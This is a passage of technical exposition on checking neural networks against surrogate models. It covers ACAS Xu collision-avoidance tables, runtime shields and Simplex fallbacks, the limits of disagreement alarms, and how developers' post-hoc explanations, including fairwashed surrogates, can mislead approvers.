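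Whether a verifier can finish depends on the network's size, and much of the research still uses small networks. In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested their method on 817 problems involving aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 hidden neurons each and networks that classify small images such as handwritten digits. The problems concern two runs of the same network, for example whether similar inputs always produce similar outputs. Fukuda and colleagues describe proofs about how several runs relate to each other as "much underexplored".

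### An aircraft system in which the table came first

The aircraft networks imitate part of ACAS Xu, a system that keeps unmanned aircraft from colliding with other aircraft. Once a second, ACAS Xu issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, which requires no turn, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The choice depends on seven inputs:

- the distance to the other aircraft, known as the intruder
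- the direction in which the intruder lies
- the intruder's heading
- the two aircraft's speeds (two inputs)
- the time until they are no longer separated vertically
- the previous advisory

Engineers computed the best advisories in advance and stored them in lookup tables. For each combination of inputs on a grid, a table lists a score for how bad the outcome of each advisory is expected to be, and the system picks the advisory with the lowest score. The tables take up about 4 gigabytes, but a recent flight computer may have 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to imitate an early prototype of the tables. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons, and all 45 together need about 2.4 megabytes.

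In most of the cases so far, a developer extracted a simpler model from a black box. With ACAS Xu, the model that regulators recognise came first, and the black box imitates it. That model is a table with hundreds of millions of entries, too many for a person to read as an explanation. The approver still faces the same question, because the model that would fly the aircraft is not the one that has the approval.

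In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) compared five of the 45 networks with the tables at every grid point those networks cover. The networks agreed with the tables at 92% to 99% of points where the tables required no turn, but at only 57% to 70% of points where they required one. The networks learned from a prototype of the tables, and later changes to the tables may explain some of the disagreement.

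An overall fidelity figure would hide most of the problem, because the tables rarely require a turn at long range. More than 10,000 feet from the intruder, they give "clear of conflict" about 95% of the time, and a program that never turned the aircraft would agree with them that often. Within 5,000 feet, they give it only 15% of the time.

### The table as a fallback

Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, treated the table as the specification and looked for every place where a network might depart from it. They assumed that both aircraft were at the same altitude and fixed their speeds at 438 and 414 feet per second, which left three varying inputs besides the previous advisory. Their procedure had four steps:

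1. They divided the inputs into 304,000 boxes whose corners are grid points of the table.
2. For each box, they listed the advisories that the table gives at the corners.
3. They tried to prove that the network gives one of these advisories at every point in the box, including the points between the corners.
4. Wherever they could not prove this, they stored the table's own entries for the box.

In operation, the system checks whether the current situation falls in one of the stored boxes. If so, it uses the table. Otherwise, it uses the network.

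For the third step, they began with a fast tool that overestimates the range of a network's outputs. A positive answer is a proof, but a negative answer is inconclusive. The tool went through all the boxes in about 15 minutes. They passed the undecided boxes to slower, exact solvers, which took between 48 and 63 hours, depending on the set of networks. Covering every combination of speeds would require about 36.8 million boxes, 121 times as many. If those boxes were equally difficult, the exact solvers would take between eight and ten months.

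In 87% of the boxes, the table gives the same advisory at every corner, so a network that passes the check must give that advisory throughout the box. In the other boxes the corners differ, and the network may give any of their advisories anywhere in the box. To infer the combined system's safety from the table's, someone would also have to prove that the table keeps the aircraft apart even when each advisory comes from an arbitrary corner of the current box. This is step 2 of the transfer argument, with a small error in position instead of output. Damour and colleagues used simulations to compare their design with the table over whole encounters.

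Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, rebuilt the design for two simplified systems, one for turning the aircraft and one for making it climb or descend. They ran the networks at every grid point and stored the correct advisory wherever a network was wrong, but they did not prove anything about boxes.

| | Turning system | Climbing and descending system |
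|---|---|---|
| Grid points | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Networks correct | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Memory for stored corrections | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |

The combined system matches the table at every grid point, however bad the network is. A worse network only increases the space taken up by stored corrections. For the climbing and descending system, these corrections take up more than 99% of the memory, even though the networks are wrong at only about one point in 45.

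The guarantee does not cover situations that fall between grid points. The combined system rounds each situation to the nearest grid point before it chooses an advisory, while the original tables interpolate. The two can therefore give different advisories in flight even though they agree at every grid point.

Exhaustive checking could still appeal to a regulator. In its guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks developers to estimate how much worse a model might do on new inputs than in testing. According to Christensen and colleagues, the agency acknowledges in the guidance that statistical limits of this kind are usually too loose for large networks. If a system has a finite number of possible inputs, checking them all removes the need for such an estimate, because no new inputs remain. But a full-scale ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion grid points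 for each network, compared with 54,000 in the simplified turning system.

### Near collisions over whole encounters

All these comparisons concern one advisory at a time. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, asked whether the original 45 networks keep two aircraft apart over an entire encounter. To make the task as easy as possible for the networks, they assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows each advisory immediately, and an intruder that flies in a straight line at constant speed. They counted a near collision if the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally while at the same altitude.

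Bak and Tran searched backwards from the possible near collisions. They divided these into about 1.27 million groups, worked out which situations could have led to each group one second earlier, and repeated this second by second. If they reached a moment when the aircraft were still too far apart for the system to be active, they had found a complete encounter that ends in a near collision. To keep the number of situations finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks. They then replayed the encounters they found on the original networks, without rounding.

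The search usually found a near collision within a minute. In one case, the intruder approached from behind while the unmanned aircraft was already moving out of its path, and the networks turned the unmanned aircraft back into it. A system can reduce the total number of collisions and still cause some that would not have happened without it.

Random simulation was much less effective. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters in each of two settings. When the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, a batch contained 17.07 near collisions on average. When they started at different altitudes and the gap was closing, the average was 0.07, so about 93% of such batches would contain none. After a batch with none, an approver could say with 95% confidence that at most about 2 encounters in a million end in a near collision. That would be correct even though the networks are unsafe in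 encounters that a backward search can find.

Bak and Tran also proved that the version with rounding never allows a near collision under narrower conditions, in which the unmanned aircraft flies at between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes on a large server. At 964 feet per second, they found a near collision with the original networks.

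The proof applies to the networks with rounded inputs, so an operator relying on it would have to round inputs in deployment too. But the proof requires only running the networks, and their size and internal structure hardly matter. An approver could therefore check a network this way even if the developer keeps its weights secret.

### Faults in the table itself

Bak and Tran did not run the lookup table on the encounters in which the networks failed, so we can't attribute every failure to poor imitation. In one encounter, the networks commanded a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but the unmanned aircraft was too slow to get clear. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might solve the problem. If so, a table with the same range might have failed too. Poor imitation seems more likely to have caused the failure in which the aircraft turned back into the intruder's path, but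 confirming that would require running the table on the same encounter.

Boniol and colleagues checked the five ACAS Xu tables against ten properties that other researchers had written for the networks, each stating what the system should advise in a given kind of situation. Four of the ten failed in at least one table. Earlier work had proved several of the failing properties for some of the networks, so a network can evidently satisfy a property that the table it imitates violates. A perfect copy of the table would have violated it too. Boniol and colleagues ask whether the table or the properties should be authoritative. Until someone decides, proving that a network matches the table shows only that the network is as safe as the table.

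As an alternative to the networks, Boniol and colleagues also converted each table into a binary decision diagram, which works like a decision tree but stores identical branches only once. The diagrams give the same advisory as the tables at every grid point. Each takes up 1.8 to 2.8 megabytes, compared with 944 for the table it replaces. On a desktop computer, a diagram took 0.45 microseconds on average to produce an advisory, while the networks took 1.58. The diagrams amount to about 1.5 million lines of code, too many for anyone to read in full, but software can check properties on them exactly.

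The diagrams store only the chosen advisory. ACAS Xu also needs the cost of each alternative when it has to avoid several intruders at once, so networks that output a score for every advisory may still be useful there. For a single intruder, a developer can store the table's own decisions in about 12 megabytes and doesn't need to prove anything about a network that imitates them.

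## Runtime checks that let the surrogate overrule the model

Engineers who cannot prove how a network will behave can still control which of its actions take effect. The aircraft design does some of this by using a lookup table wherever a proof about the network failed, but it relies on proofs about the network everywhere else. A runtime check can work without such proofs by examining each action during operation and, if necessary, replacing it with one from a verified controller.

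### The Simplex architecture

Many such checks follow a design from the 1990s known as Simplex, which engineers first used to try out new controllers on safety-critical machines. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, describe its three parts:

- a high-performance controller, such as a neural network, with no guarantee of safety
- a safe controller, which is simpler and usually performs less well
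- a monitor, which determines which of the two is in control

The network runs by default, and the safe controller takes over when the system gets close to danger.

Nesti and colleagues tried this on a real pendulum balanced at the end of a rotating arm. They estimated the region of states from which the safe controller can restore balance, and gave every state a score that is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the region's edge. If the score reaches 1, the monitor switches to the safe controller. It switches back only when the score falls below 0.1, which keeps the two controllers from alternating rapidly. When someone pushed the pendulum hard, the network drove it towards instability, and the safe controller took over and steadied it.

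The switching rule depends only on the state of the pendulum and on what the safe controller can do from there, not on how the network behaves. Because the rule checks only the current state, a single bad action might carry the pendulum beyond the point of recovery before the next check. Nesti and colleagues note that a guarantee against this would require predicting the next state. They left the prediction out because the system had little time and computing power to spare, and because their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious. The omission caused no failures in their experiments.

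### Extracting a program and proving an invariant

The shield of Zhu and colleagues does predict the next state. Its safe controller is a program extracted from the network, so here the surrogate has the power to overrule the model it imitates. They build and run the shield in five steps:

1. Choose a simple form for the program, such as a weighted sum of the state variables, and set all the weights to zero.
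2. Run slightly altered versions of the program in a simulator. Adjust the weights towards versions whose actions are closer to the network's, with a large penalty for reaching an unsafe state.
3. Search for a polynomial h that is positive in every unsafe state, zero or negative in every starting state, and never increases from one step to the next while the program is in control.
4. If the search fails, shrink the set of starting states and try again. Add further programs until all the starting states are covered.
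5. In operation, predict the state that the network's action would lead to. If h is zero or negative there, use the network's action. Otherwise, use the program's.

The states where h is zero or negative form an invariant. A system that starts there and follows the program can never reach an unsafe state, because h would have to rise above zero on the way.

Zhu and colleagues write that the program's safety proof "does not automatically lift to a safety argument of the neural network". The fifth step addresses this with a shield that uses the network's action only when it leads to a state inside the invariant. Otherwise, the shield uses the program's action, which Zhu and colleagues have proved leads to such a state. The system therefore stays inside the invariant however the network behaves.

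They tested the shield on a simulated pendulum that had to stay within 30 degrees of upright and turn no faster than 30 degrees per second. In 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps each, the network on its own violated these limits 41 times. With the shield, there were no violations. The shield replaced the network's action 414 times in 5 million decisions, or about once in 12,000.

### What the shield costs and what the network adds

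Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment on 15 simulated systems, and the shield prevented every violation. In seven of them, the network had no violations even without the shield, and the shield never intervened. The table shows six of the 15 systems. The pendulum here had a stricter limit of 23 degrees, for which the program needed three separate formulas. The last two columns give the average number of steps each controller took to bring the system to a steady state.

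| System | Network's violations without shield | Interventions in 5 million decisions | Added running time | Steps, shielded network | Steps, program alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood glucose control | 0 | 0 | 5.2% | 2,464 | 2,599 |
| Pendulum | 60 | 65 | 9.7% | 44.2 | 58.6 |
| Cart and pole | 47 | 1,799 | 5.6% | 681.3 | 1,912.6 |
| Self-driving car | 61 | 236 | 4.7% | 145.9 | 513.6 |
| Eight-car platoon | 40 | 1,080 | 6.1% | 38.5 | 55.4 |
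| Oscillator with filter | 371 | 93,703 | 21.3% | 693.5 | 1,135.3 |

The oscillator, which has 18 state variables, was the hardest case. Its network often crossed the boundary between safe and unsafe states, so the shield intervened in almost 2% of decisions. Zhu and colleagues found that 74% of those interventions prevented an unsafe action and the rest were unnecessary.

A developer might choose the shielded network over the program alone because it was faster in all 15 systems, as the last two columns show. On the cart and pole, it needed about a third as many steps, and a developer could reasonably accept 6% more computation for that. The case is weaker for blood glucose, where the network saved only about 5% of the steps. An approver might prefer the program alone in that case, since it has the same safety proof and is much easier to repair.

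Making the invariant more complicated can reduce interventions. In a separate test on the pendulum, Zhu and colleagues raised the highest power in the polynomial from 4 to 8, and interventions fell from 40,542 to 30,787. The larger polynomial traces the boundary of the safe region more closely, so the shield overrules fewer harmless actions. But it takes longer to compute. For the self-driving car, the same change raised the added running time from 7% to 27%.

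### Why a poor imitation can still keep the system safe

The safety argument does not depend on the program resembling the network. Take the one-dimensional system again, where the next state is x′ = x + u, the safe states lie between −1 and 1, and the program is u = −0.5x. Suppose the network is useless and always outputs 0.3. Starting from 0, it would move the state to 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and then 1.2, which is unsafe. A shield that predicts the 1.2 uses the program's output of −0.45 instead, which moves the state from 0.9 to 0.45. The network then takes control again. Over time, the shield intervenes in about two of every five steps, and the state never leaves the safe interval.

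The program would output 0.3 only at x = −0.6, a state this run never visits. The program's fidelity over the run is therefore zero, but the guarantee still holds.

The network u = −1.5x, which was safe despite exceeding the limit on the gap, shows the opposite case. The shield never intervenes, because none of the network's actions would take the state out of the interval. It intervenes only when an action would leave the invariant, and two models can disagree widely without that happening.

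Fidelity can still affect how often the shield intervenes. Zhu and colleagues imitate the network because they expect a program that resembles it to have an invariant that the network seldom tries to leave. They attribute the unnecessary interventions on the oscillator to the heavy penalty for unsafe states during extraction, which put safety ahead of resemblance. The program imitated the network less closely and the shield intervened more often, but the system stayed safe.

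A shield does not need a surrogate. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) use a standard linear controller as the backup, not one extracted from the network. Before each action, the shield predicts what would happen if the network acted once and the backup then took over. It lets the network act only if the system would very probably stay safe and return to the backup's invariant set. They call the safety proof "policy-agnostic" because it makes no assumptions about the network. The network was still unsafe on its own at the end of training, but the shielded system had no violations.

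One of their tests shows that a safety record may reveal little about the network. A simulated one-legged robot had to hop without falling. It never fell, but the shield intervened at every step, so the backup controller was always in control. An approver who wants to know whether the network contributes anything should therefore ask for the intervention rate, the share of steps at which the shield overrules the network. According to *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026), a high rate indicates a mismatch between the shield and the network.

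### Approving the combined system

An approver who accepts a shielded network is approving a system that combines the network, the program, the invariant and the software that switches between them. Rudin's objection to examining one model and running another loses its force here, because the program that the approver examined also runs and can overrule the network. The program contributes to safety as a controller, and the safety proof does not depend on whether it also explains the network.

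Aviation already has a standard for such systems, ASTM F3269. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2023) explains that the standard treats every output of the AI component as "unassured". The monitor is conventional software that is certified separately, and a trusted fallback takes over when the monitor finds the AI component unreliable. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly for assuring whole systems instead of evaluating models on their own.

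The approval covers the network only while the shield is running. If an operator switched off the oscillator's shield to avoid the 21% it adds to running time, the safety proof would no longer apply to the running system. The guarantee also covers only the stated safety property. For example, a shield can keep a self-driving car out of the canals beside the road without ensuring that it reaches its destination.

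The infusion pump could use a simple shield that delivers a dose only if the tree and the network both allow it. Earlier, the manufacturer's figures fitted both a safe network and one that allowed all 100 hazardous requests. With the shield, a pump containing either network would block 1,100 of the 10,000 logged requests, including every hazardous one, so the hospital board would no longer need to know which network it had. The board would still have to establish that the tree blocks every hazardous request, including kinds missing from the log, but a doctor can examine the tree's three rules far more easily than a neural network.

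However, with this shield the network can never allow a dose that the tree would block, and it adds only 100 refusals of non-hazardous requests, so patients would be better off with the tree alone. A network could improve on the tree only if the shield let it depart from the tree's rules when doing so was safe. Zhu and colleagues' shield allows this, but using it for the pump would require predicting how each dose will affect the patient.

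### Alarms that fire when the models disagree

Another kind of runtime check compares the two models' outputs and triggers when they differ by more than a set threshold. It resembles a shield but does not test whether the network's action is dangerous, so its safety depends on the threshold.

In the one-dimensional system, a threshold of 0.5 is safe because any action within 0.5 of the program's keeps the state in the interval. With a threshold of 0.8, the network that always outputs 0.3 could move the state out of the interval without triggering the alarm. At x = 0.9 the program outputs −0.45, so the gap is only 0.75, but the state moves to 1.2. Even the safe threshold would cause false alarms on the harmless network u = −1.5x whenever the state was more than 0.5 from zero.

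Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, built a tool, Aegis, around a disagreement check. For a simulated drone, Aegis computes −0.48 times the angle minus 1.29 times the angular velocity. If the network's command differs from this value by more than 0.59, the system uses the computed value instead. Shi and colleagues do not make the linear formula imitate the network, because it could pick up unsafe behaviour from an unsafe network. Instead, they start from a standard controller and adjust it until they can verify that it is safe from every starting state.

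Aegis uses a threshold chosen through simulations to prevent violations with as few unnecessary interventions as possible. On eight systems, the networks alone violated the safety property in an average of 79 runs out of 1,000, while with Aegis there were no violations. Aegis also intervened less often than the shields of Zhu and colleagues, 313 times on average compared with 473, and added less than half as much running time.

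Shi and colleagues used a linear approximation of each system to verify that the linear program is safe when it is in control from the start. They did not prove that it can recover from every state in which it might take over after an alarm, or that the threshold catches every dangerous command. Even if 1,000 runs of one system produce no violations, the true violation rate could be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

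In their own tests, the results depended heavily on the threshold. When they set it at random, violations rose to an average of 117 runs in 1,000, compared with 79 with no shield. Missed alarms alone cannot explain the increase, because an alarm that never fired would have the same effect as no shield. Switching between controllers is a more likely cause, since Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can make a system unstable.

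Aegis also removed most of the networks' performance advantage, which would leave a developer little reason to run the networks. The networks alone took an average of 13.3 steps to reach a steady state, the linear programs took 25.1, and the networks with Aegis took 23.6.

For a model that gives one answer per case, an alarm based on a surrogate has a further weakness. It cannot fire when both models make the same mistake. If the black box is wrong in a share e of cases, then:

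share of cases with an error and no alarm ≥ e − (1 − fidelity)

The more closely the surrogate imitates the model, the fewer errors the alarm can catch. Suppose a diagnostic model is wrong in 10% of cases and its surrogate has a fidelity of 98%. The alarm fires only when the two disagree, which is in 2% of cases, so it misses errors in at least 8% of cases. If the fidelity rises to 99.5%, it misses errors in at least 9.5%.

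Engineers who want to check a machine's decisions look for a second method that fails in different ways. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) explains that duplicating a component leaves a system exposed to faults that the copies share, and that using different algorithms or sensors reduces this problem. A surrogate, by contrast, is extracted to reproduce the black box's outputs, including its errors.

An alarm must also trigger some action. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) states that runtime assurance requires a backup and a switching condition, "not simply an alarm". It adds that frequent unnecessary stopping does not resolve the conflict between safety and usefulness.

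### An accurate model of the environment

The proof behind a shield applies to equations that model the system. Zhu and colleagues describe each system with a formula for how its state changes, simplify the formula where necessary, and divide time into steps of a hundredth of a second. They can allow for disturbances, such as a bend in the road, if they know how large these can be. If the real system behaves differently from the equations, both the invariant and the prediction of the next state may be wrong.

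A small error in the assumed dynamics can make the shield fail. Suppose the motor in the one-dimensional system is 50% stronger than the engineers think, so the next state is really x + 1.5u. At x = 0.7, the shield predicts that the network's output of 0.3 will lead to exactly 1.0 and lets it through, but the state moves to 1.15.

Engineers who do not know the equations can learn the environment model from data, as Goodall and Belardinelli do. Their shielded systems violated the safety property early in training, before the model was well calibrated. Their guarantee is also probabilistic. For the hopping robot, they tolerated a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure at each step, which can add up to 10% over 1,000 steps. The theorem therefore guarantees only a 90% chance of a safe run, although the robot never fell in their tests.

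*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that some quick switching checks are only as good as their certificates, the mathematical conditions that define the safe region. Shielding also fell short in the tests reported in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026), succeeding in 97% of 200 runs in one setting with obstacles and 99% in another. Repairing the certificate once for each new obstacle succeeded in every run.

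This condition is hard to meet in medicine. Zhu and colleagues' glucose shield keeps blood sugar above a minimum in a simplified model of how glucose and insulin interact, but a real patient may have an infection or skip a meal. To cover such patients, the engineers would have to allow for a wide range of responses, and the shield would then overrule the network more often.

### Sensors the shield can rely on

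A shield applies its rules to the state that the sensors measure. Nesti and colleagues took this into account when they built a second system, a small rover that drives itself along a corridor. Its safe controller lowers the speed limit as the rover approaches an obstacle and finally stops the rover. This part of the system uses only LiDAR, which measures distances with a laser, because camera images are less reliable for judging distance. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the LiDAR detected it and the rover stopped.

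If the LiDAR reported an obstacle as farther away than it was, the safe controller would let the rover drive into it. Nesti and colleagues never saw this happen and expect it only from a malfunction or a deliberate attack, but they recommend adding a separate check for faulty sensors.

The problem is harder when a neural network also does the sensing. He and Schumann studied an aircraft that steers along a runway using a network that takes camera images and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line. Dirt in certain places on the lens made the system fail. A shield that relied on the same network for the aircraft's position would act on the same wrong estimate. The pump's tree has a similar weakness, since its first rule depends on the breathing sensor. If the sensor slipped and reported normal breathing, the tree could allow a dose it should have blocked.

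### A fallback that works in time

The fallback controller must be able to keep the system safe from any state in which it might have to take over. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) distinguishes safe states from recoverable ones, from which the fallback can bring the system back without leaving the safe states. A car speeding towards a wall is still in a safe state just before the crash, but not a recoverable one, because the brakes can no longer stop it in time. The paper calls confusing the two a common error. It also requires the fallback to have more control over the system than the network it replaces, because otherwise it may be unable to undo what the network has done.

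Some methods assume a suitable fallback exists. The guarantee in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, requires an acceptable fallback action in every state the system encounters. The rover easily meets this requirement as long as it has room to stop, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air.

The pump can withhold the next dose but cannot remove the drug already in the patient's blood, so its shield has to act before the patient's breathing slows. It may need to block a dose requested while the patient is still breathing normally, so a rule about the current breathing rate is not enough. The tree's limit on the total dose over four hours helps, but someone would have to show that it is low enough for every patient who uses the pump.

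### Why loans and diagnoses rarely fit

*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) proposes extending runtime shielding from robots to systems that deal with people, including language models. Shielding is attractive there because it does not depend on how developers trained the main model. But decisions about credit or illness usually lack several of the conditions that make a shield work for a pendulum.

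A safety property has to be something the system can check before it acts. A lender might want never to refuse anyone who would have repaid, but nobody can observe whether an applicant will repay when the application arrives, and after a refusal nobody will find out. A hospital might want never to miss a cancer, but if the program could measure directly whether the patient had cancer, the hospital wouldn't need a diagnostic model.

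There are also no equations of motion for a borrower's finances. The nearest equivalent would be a statistical prediction of whether the applicant will repay, which is what the black box already does. A shield built on a second prediction might catch some errors but could not guarantee anything about an individual applicant.

The lack of a safe fallback may be the most serious difficulty. Refusing every doubtful loan harms people who would have repaid, and granting every one harms people who cannot. In medicine, both treating a healthy patient and sending a sick one home can cause injury. Referring doubtful cases to a loan officer or a doctor is often sensible, but no one has proved that the person will decide correctly, and referral takes time that an emergency patient may not have.

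Narrower rules can meet the conditions. A lender's software can reject any loan offer with an interest rate above the legal maximum. A hospital's software can stop a prescription for a drug on the patient's allergy list and ask a doctor to choose another. Both rules compare the model's output with a recorded fact, so they need accurate records but no surrogate.

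## Explanations made by parties who want approval

Shields are rarely suitable for decisions about loans, bail or diagnoses, so an approver in these fields depends more on what the developer submits. Unlike researchers who extract a surrogate for an experiment, a company waiting for approval has a reason to make the black box look better than it is, and the company usually chooses the surrogate.

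### Many surrogates for one model

At a fidelity of 98%, the infusion pump's tree could disagree with the network on any 200 of the 10,000 logged requests. Short trees can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible sets of 200 disagreements, but a developer who varies the training sample, the tree's size or the features it may use can often find several trees with nearly the same fidelity and quite different rules. This is the Rashomon effect again, except that the trees are fitted to the black box's outputs instead of real outcomes.

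Suppose the infusion pump contains the unsafe network, which allows all 100 hazardous requests, and the manufacturer has extracted two trees. The tree it submitted blocks those requests and has a fidelity of 98%. The other tree allows them, as the network does, but otherwise gives the same answers as the first. It disagrees with the network on only 100 requests, so its fidelity is 99%. A doctor reading this second tree would have a good chance of noticing the danger. By submitting the first, the manufacturer hides the network's worst fault and loses only one percentage point of fidelity.

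*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) describes explaining a finished model as an underdetermined task, because many different explanations satisfy it. The provider picks the explanation method, its settings and sometimes the reference data, and by training the model also influences the exact shape of the boundary between decisions. According to the paper, this gives the provider enough freedom to produce explanations that nobody can contest, even without tuning anything against a particular method.

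### Profits and the cost of errors

Selling a black box can be more profitable than selling a model that customers can read. Rudin points out that a company that charges for each prediction could lose its profits if an interpretable model replaced its black box. COMPAS, for example, is about as accurate as a list of three rules, but a company has no obvious way to charge courts for three rules that anyone can copy.

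The company may also avoid the consequences of its model's mistakes. Rudin calls this a "conflict of responsibility" in IAPA's *Stop Gambling with Black Box and Explainable Models on High-Stakes Decisions*, which gives the example of BreezoMeter, a proprietary model of air pollution. People in California who relied on its forecast breathed air that it rated as fine but several other models rated as dangerous.

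A developer can submit a misleading explanation without being dishonest. An engineer who believes in the product may look through several decision trees fitted to explain the model and submit the one that makes the most medical sense, which has the same effect as choosing it to deceive. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) suggests that policymakers first ask whether companies have natural incentives to act in good faith. If they don't, an explanation can still be useful as a record of how the developer justified its choices, which an overseer can challenge.

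### How a perfectly faithful surrogate can mislead

Requiring 100% fidelity would not solve the problem. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) call a surrogate misleading if it leads people to trust a model that they would reject if they could see inside it, or to reject one that they would trust. They prove that a surrogate can be misleading even when it agrees with the black box on every input that occurs.

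The proof uses two features, x₁ and x₂, that always have the same value. The black box outputs yes when x₂ is zero or more, and the surrogate outputs yes when x₁ is zero or more, so the two models always agree. But x₂ might be a feature that the law forbids using, and x₁ one that everybody considers relevant. Only an artificial input in which the two values differ would show which feature the black box uses.

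Real features are seldom perfectly correlated, so Lakkaraju and Bastani also give a condition for the imperfect case. Call a model acceptable if it uses the features people want and none that they object to. An untrustworthy black box has a misleading surrogate whenever

L + 2ε_R + ε_A ≤ ε₊

where:

- L is the share of inputs on which the best unrestricted surrogate disagrees with the black box.
- ε_R is the share on which the best acceptable black box disagrees with the actual one.
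- ε_A is the fidelity lost when a surrogate of that acceptable black box has to be acceptable too.
- ε₊ is the largest disagreement the approver will tolerate.

If L and ε_R are both 1% and ε_A is 0.5%, the left side is 3.5%, so an approver who accepts a fidelity of 96.5% could receive a misleading surrogate. ε_R is small when other features predict the forbidden one, as zip code often predicts race.

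### The bail experiment

Lakkaraju and Bastani tested this on 47 law students, all with at least some familiarity with bail decisions. They asked the students which of the 37 features in a set of US bail records a model should use and which it should leave out. The students clearly favored leaving out race and gender. The features they most wanted to include were previous jail time and previous failures to appear in court.

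The researchers then built a model that used race and gender, ignored the two favoured features, and was right about 83% of the time. The model was a readable set of rules, so the researchers could measure how many people would trust it after seeing how it worked. They also fitted three surrogates to it and showed each of 41 students either the model or one of the surrogates. The students answered yes or no to the question "Based on this explanation, would you trust the underlying model enough to deploy it?"

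| What the student saw | Race and gender | Jail and court record | Fidelity | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Included | Left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate | Left out | Left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate | Left out | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

Students who saw the last surrogate were 9.8 times as likely to trust the model as those who saw the model itself. Only about ten students read each version, so the ratio is imprecise, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The researchers had warned the students that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. In their written reasons, the students mostly mentioned whether race and gender appeared in the version they read.

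The surrogate misled the students much more about the model's reasons than about its decisions. It agreed with the model on 98.2% of defendants, so if a court had used it instead, nearly the same people would have stayed in jail, and the differences between racial groups would have been about the same. A student who had compared those groups' release rates would have seen these differences, which the list of features concealed.

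Explanations can also produce unwarranted trust without containing anything false. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) showed 83 people a model that predicted that every Black man would fail the bar exam and everyone else would pass. The model was right 93.7% of the time, less often than a model that passed everyone would have been (94.8%). Some participants saw only a candidate's profile, the prediction and a line about who had built the model. Others also saw the model's accuracy, and a third group also saw charts and similar past candidates. All of this information was correct, but none of it showed how the model worked.

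The participants who saw the most information followed the model in 82.6% of cases, compared with 69.5% for the others, and they rated it as more trustworthy than those who saw the least. Of the 28 people who saw the least, 12 raised a problem with race or gender, a larger share than in either other group. No participant fully worked out what the model was doing. The participants were members of the public recruited online, and a regulator's staff might do better, but the experiment shows why the amount of documentation is a poor guide to the quality of a submission.

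### Fairwashing

A surrogate can also misrepresent the decisions themselves. Fairwashing means explaining an unfair model with a surrogate that closely matches its decisions but looks fairer. Suppose a lender receives 100 applications from each of two groups, A and B, and its model approves 60 from A and 40 from B. Both surrogates in the table differ from the model on five applications in each group.

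| | Model | Honest surrogate | Fairwashed surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved in group A | 60 | 59 | 55 |
| Approved in group B | 40 | 41 | 45 |
| Gap, in percentage points | 20 | 18 | 10 |
| Fidelity | | 95% | 95% |

The honest surrogate's errors go in both directions and nearly cancel out, while the fairwashed surrogate's errors all narrow the gap. It refuses five people in group A whom the model approved and approves five in group B whom the model refused. No surrogate could hide more at this level of agreement, because the gap can shrink by at most the sum of the two groups' rates of disagreement, here 5% plus 5%. If the approver knows only the overall fidelity, a surrogate may be able to hide much more. When group B makes up a tenth of applicants, an overall fidelity of 95% allows disagreement on half of group B, enough to hide a gap of 50 points.

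Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, measured how much fidelity a surrogate has to give up to look fairer. They trained four types of black box on each of four datasets and measured unfairness in four ways, such as the gap in favourable outcomes between two groups. They then looked for the most faithful surrogates whose unfairness stayed below a given limit. Simple linear surrogates that were less than half as unfair as the black box still had a fidelity above these levels:

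- 92% on US census records, where the task was to predict income
- 96% on a Portuguese bank's marketing calls
- 81% on the COMPAS records from Florida
- 90% on credit card customers in Taiwan

These surrogates were only slightly less faithful than ones fitted without any limit on unfairness, so a fidelity score would not have revealed the manipulation. The results are more worrying for the COMPAS records, where the gap in favourable outcomes between black and white defendants was 24 to 28 percentage points, and halving it would hide a serious difference. The black boxes for the Taiwanese data had gaps of at most four points, so halving them hid very little.

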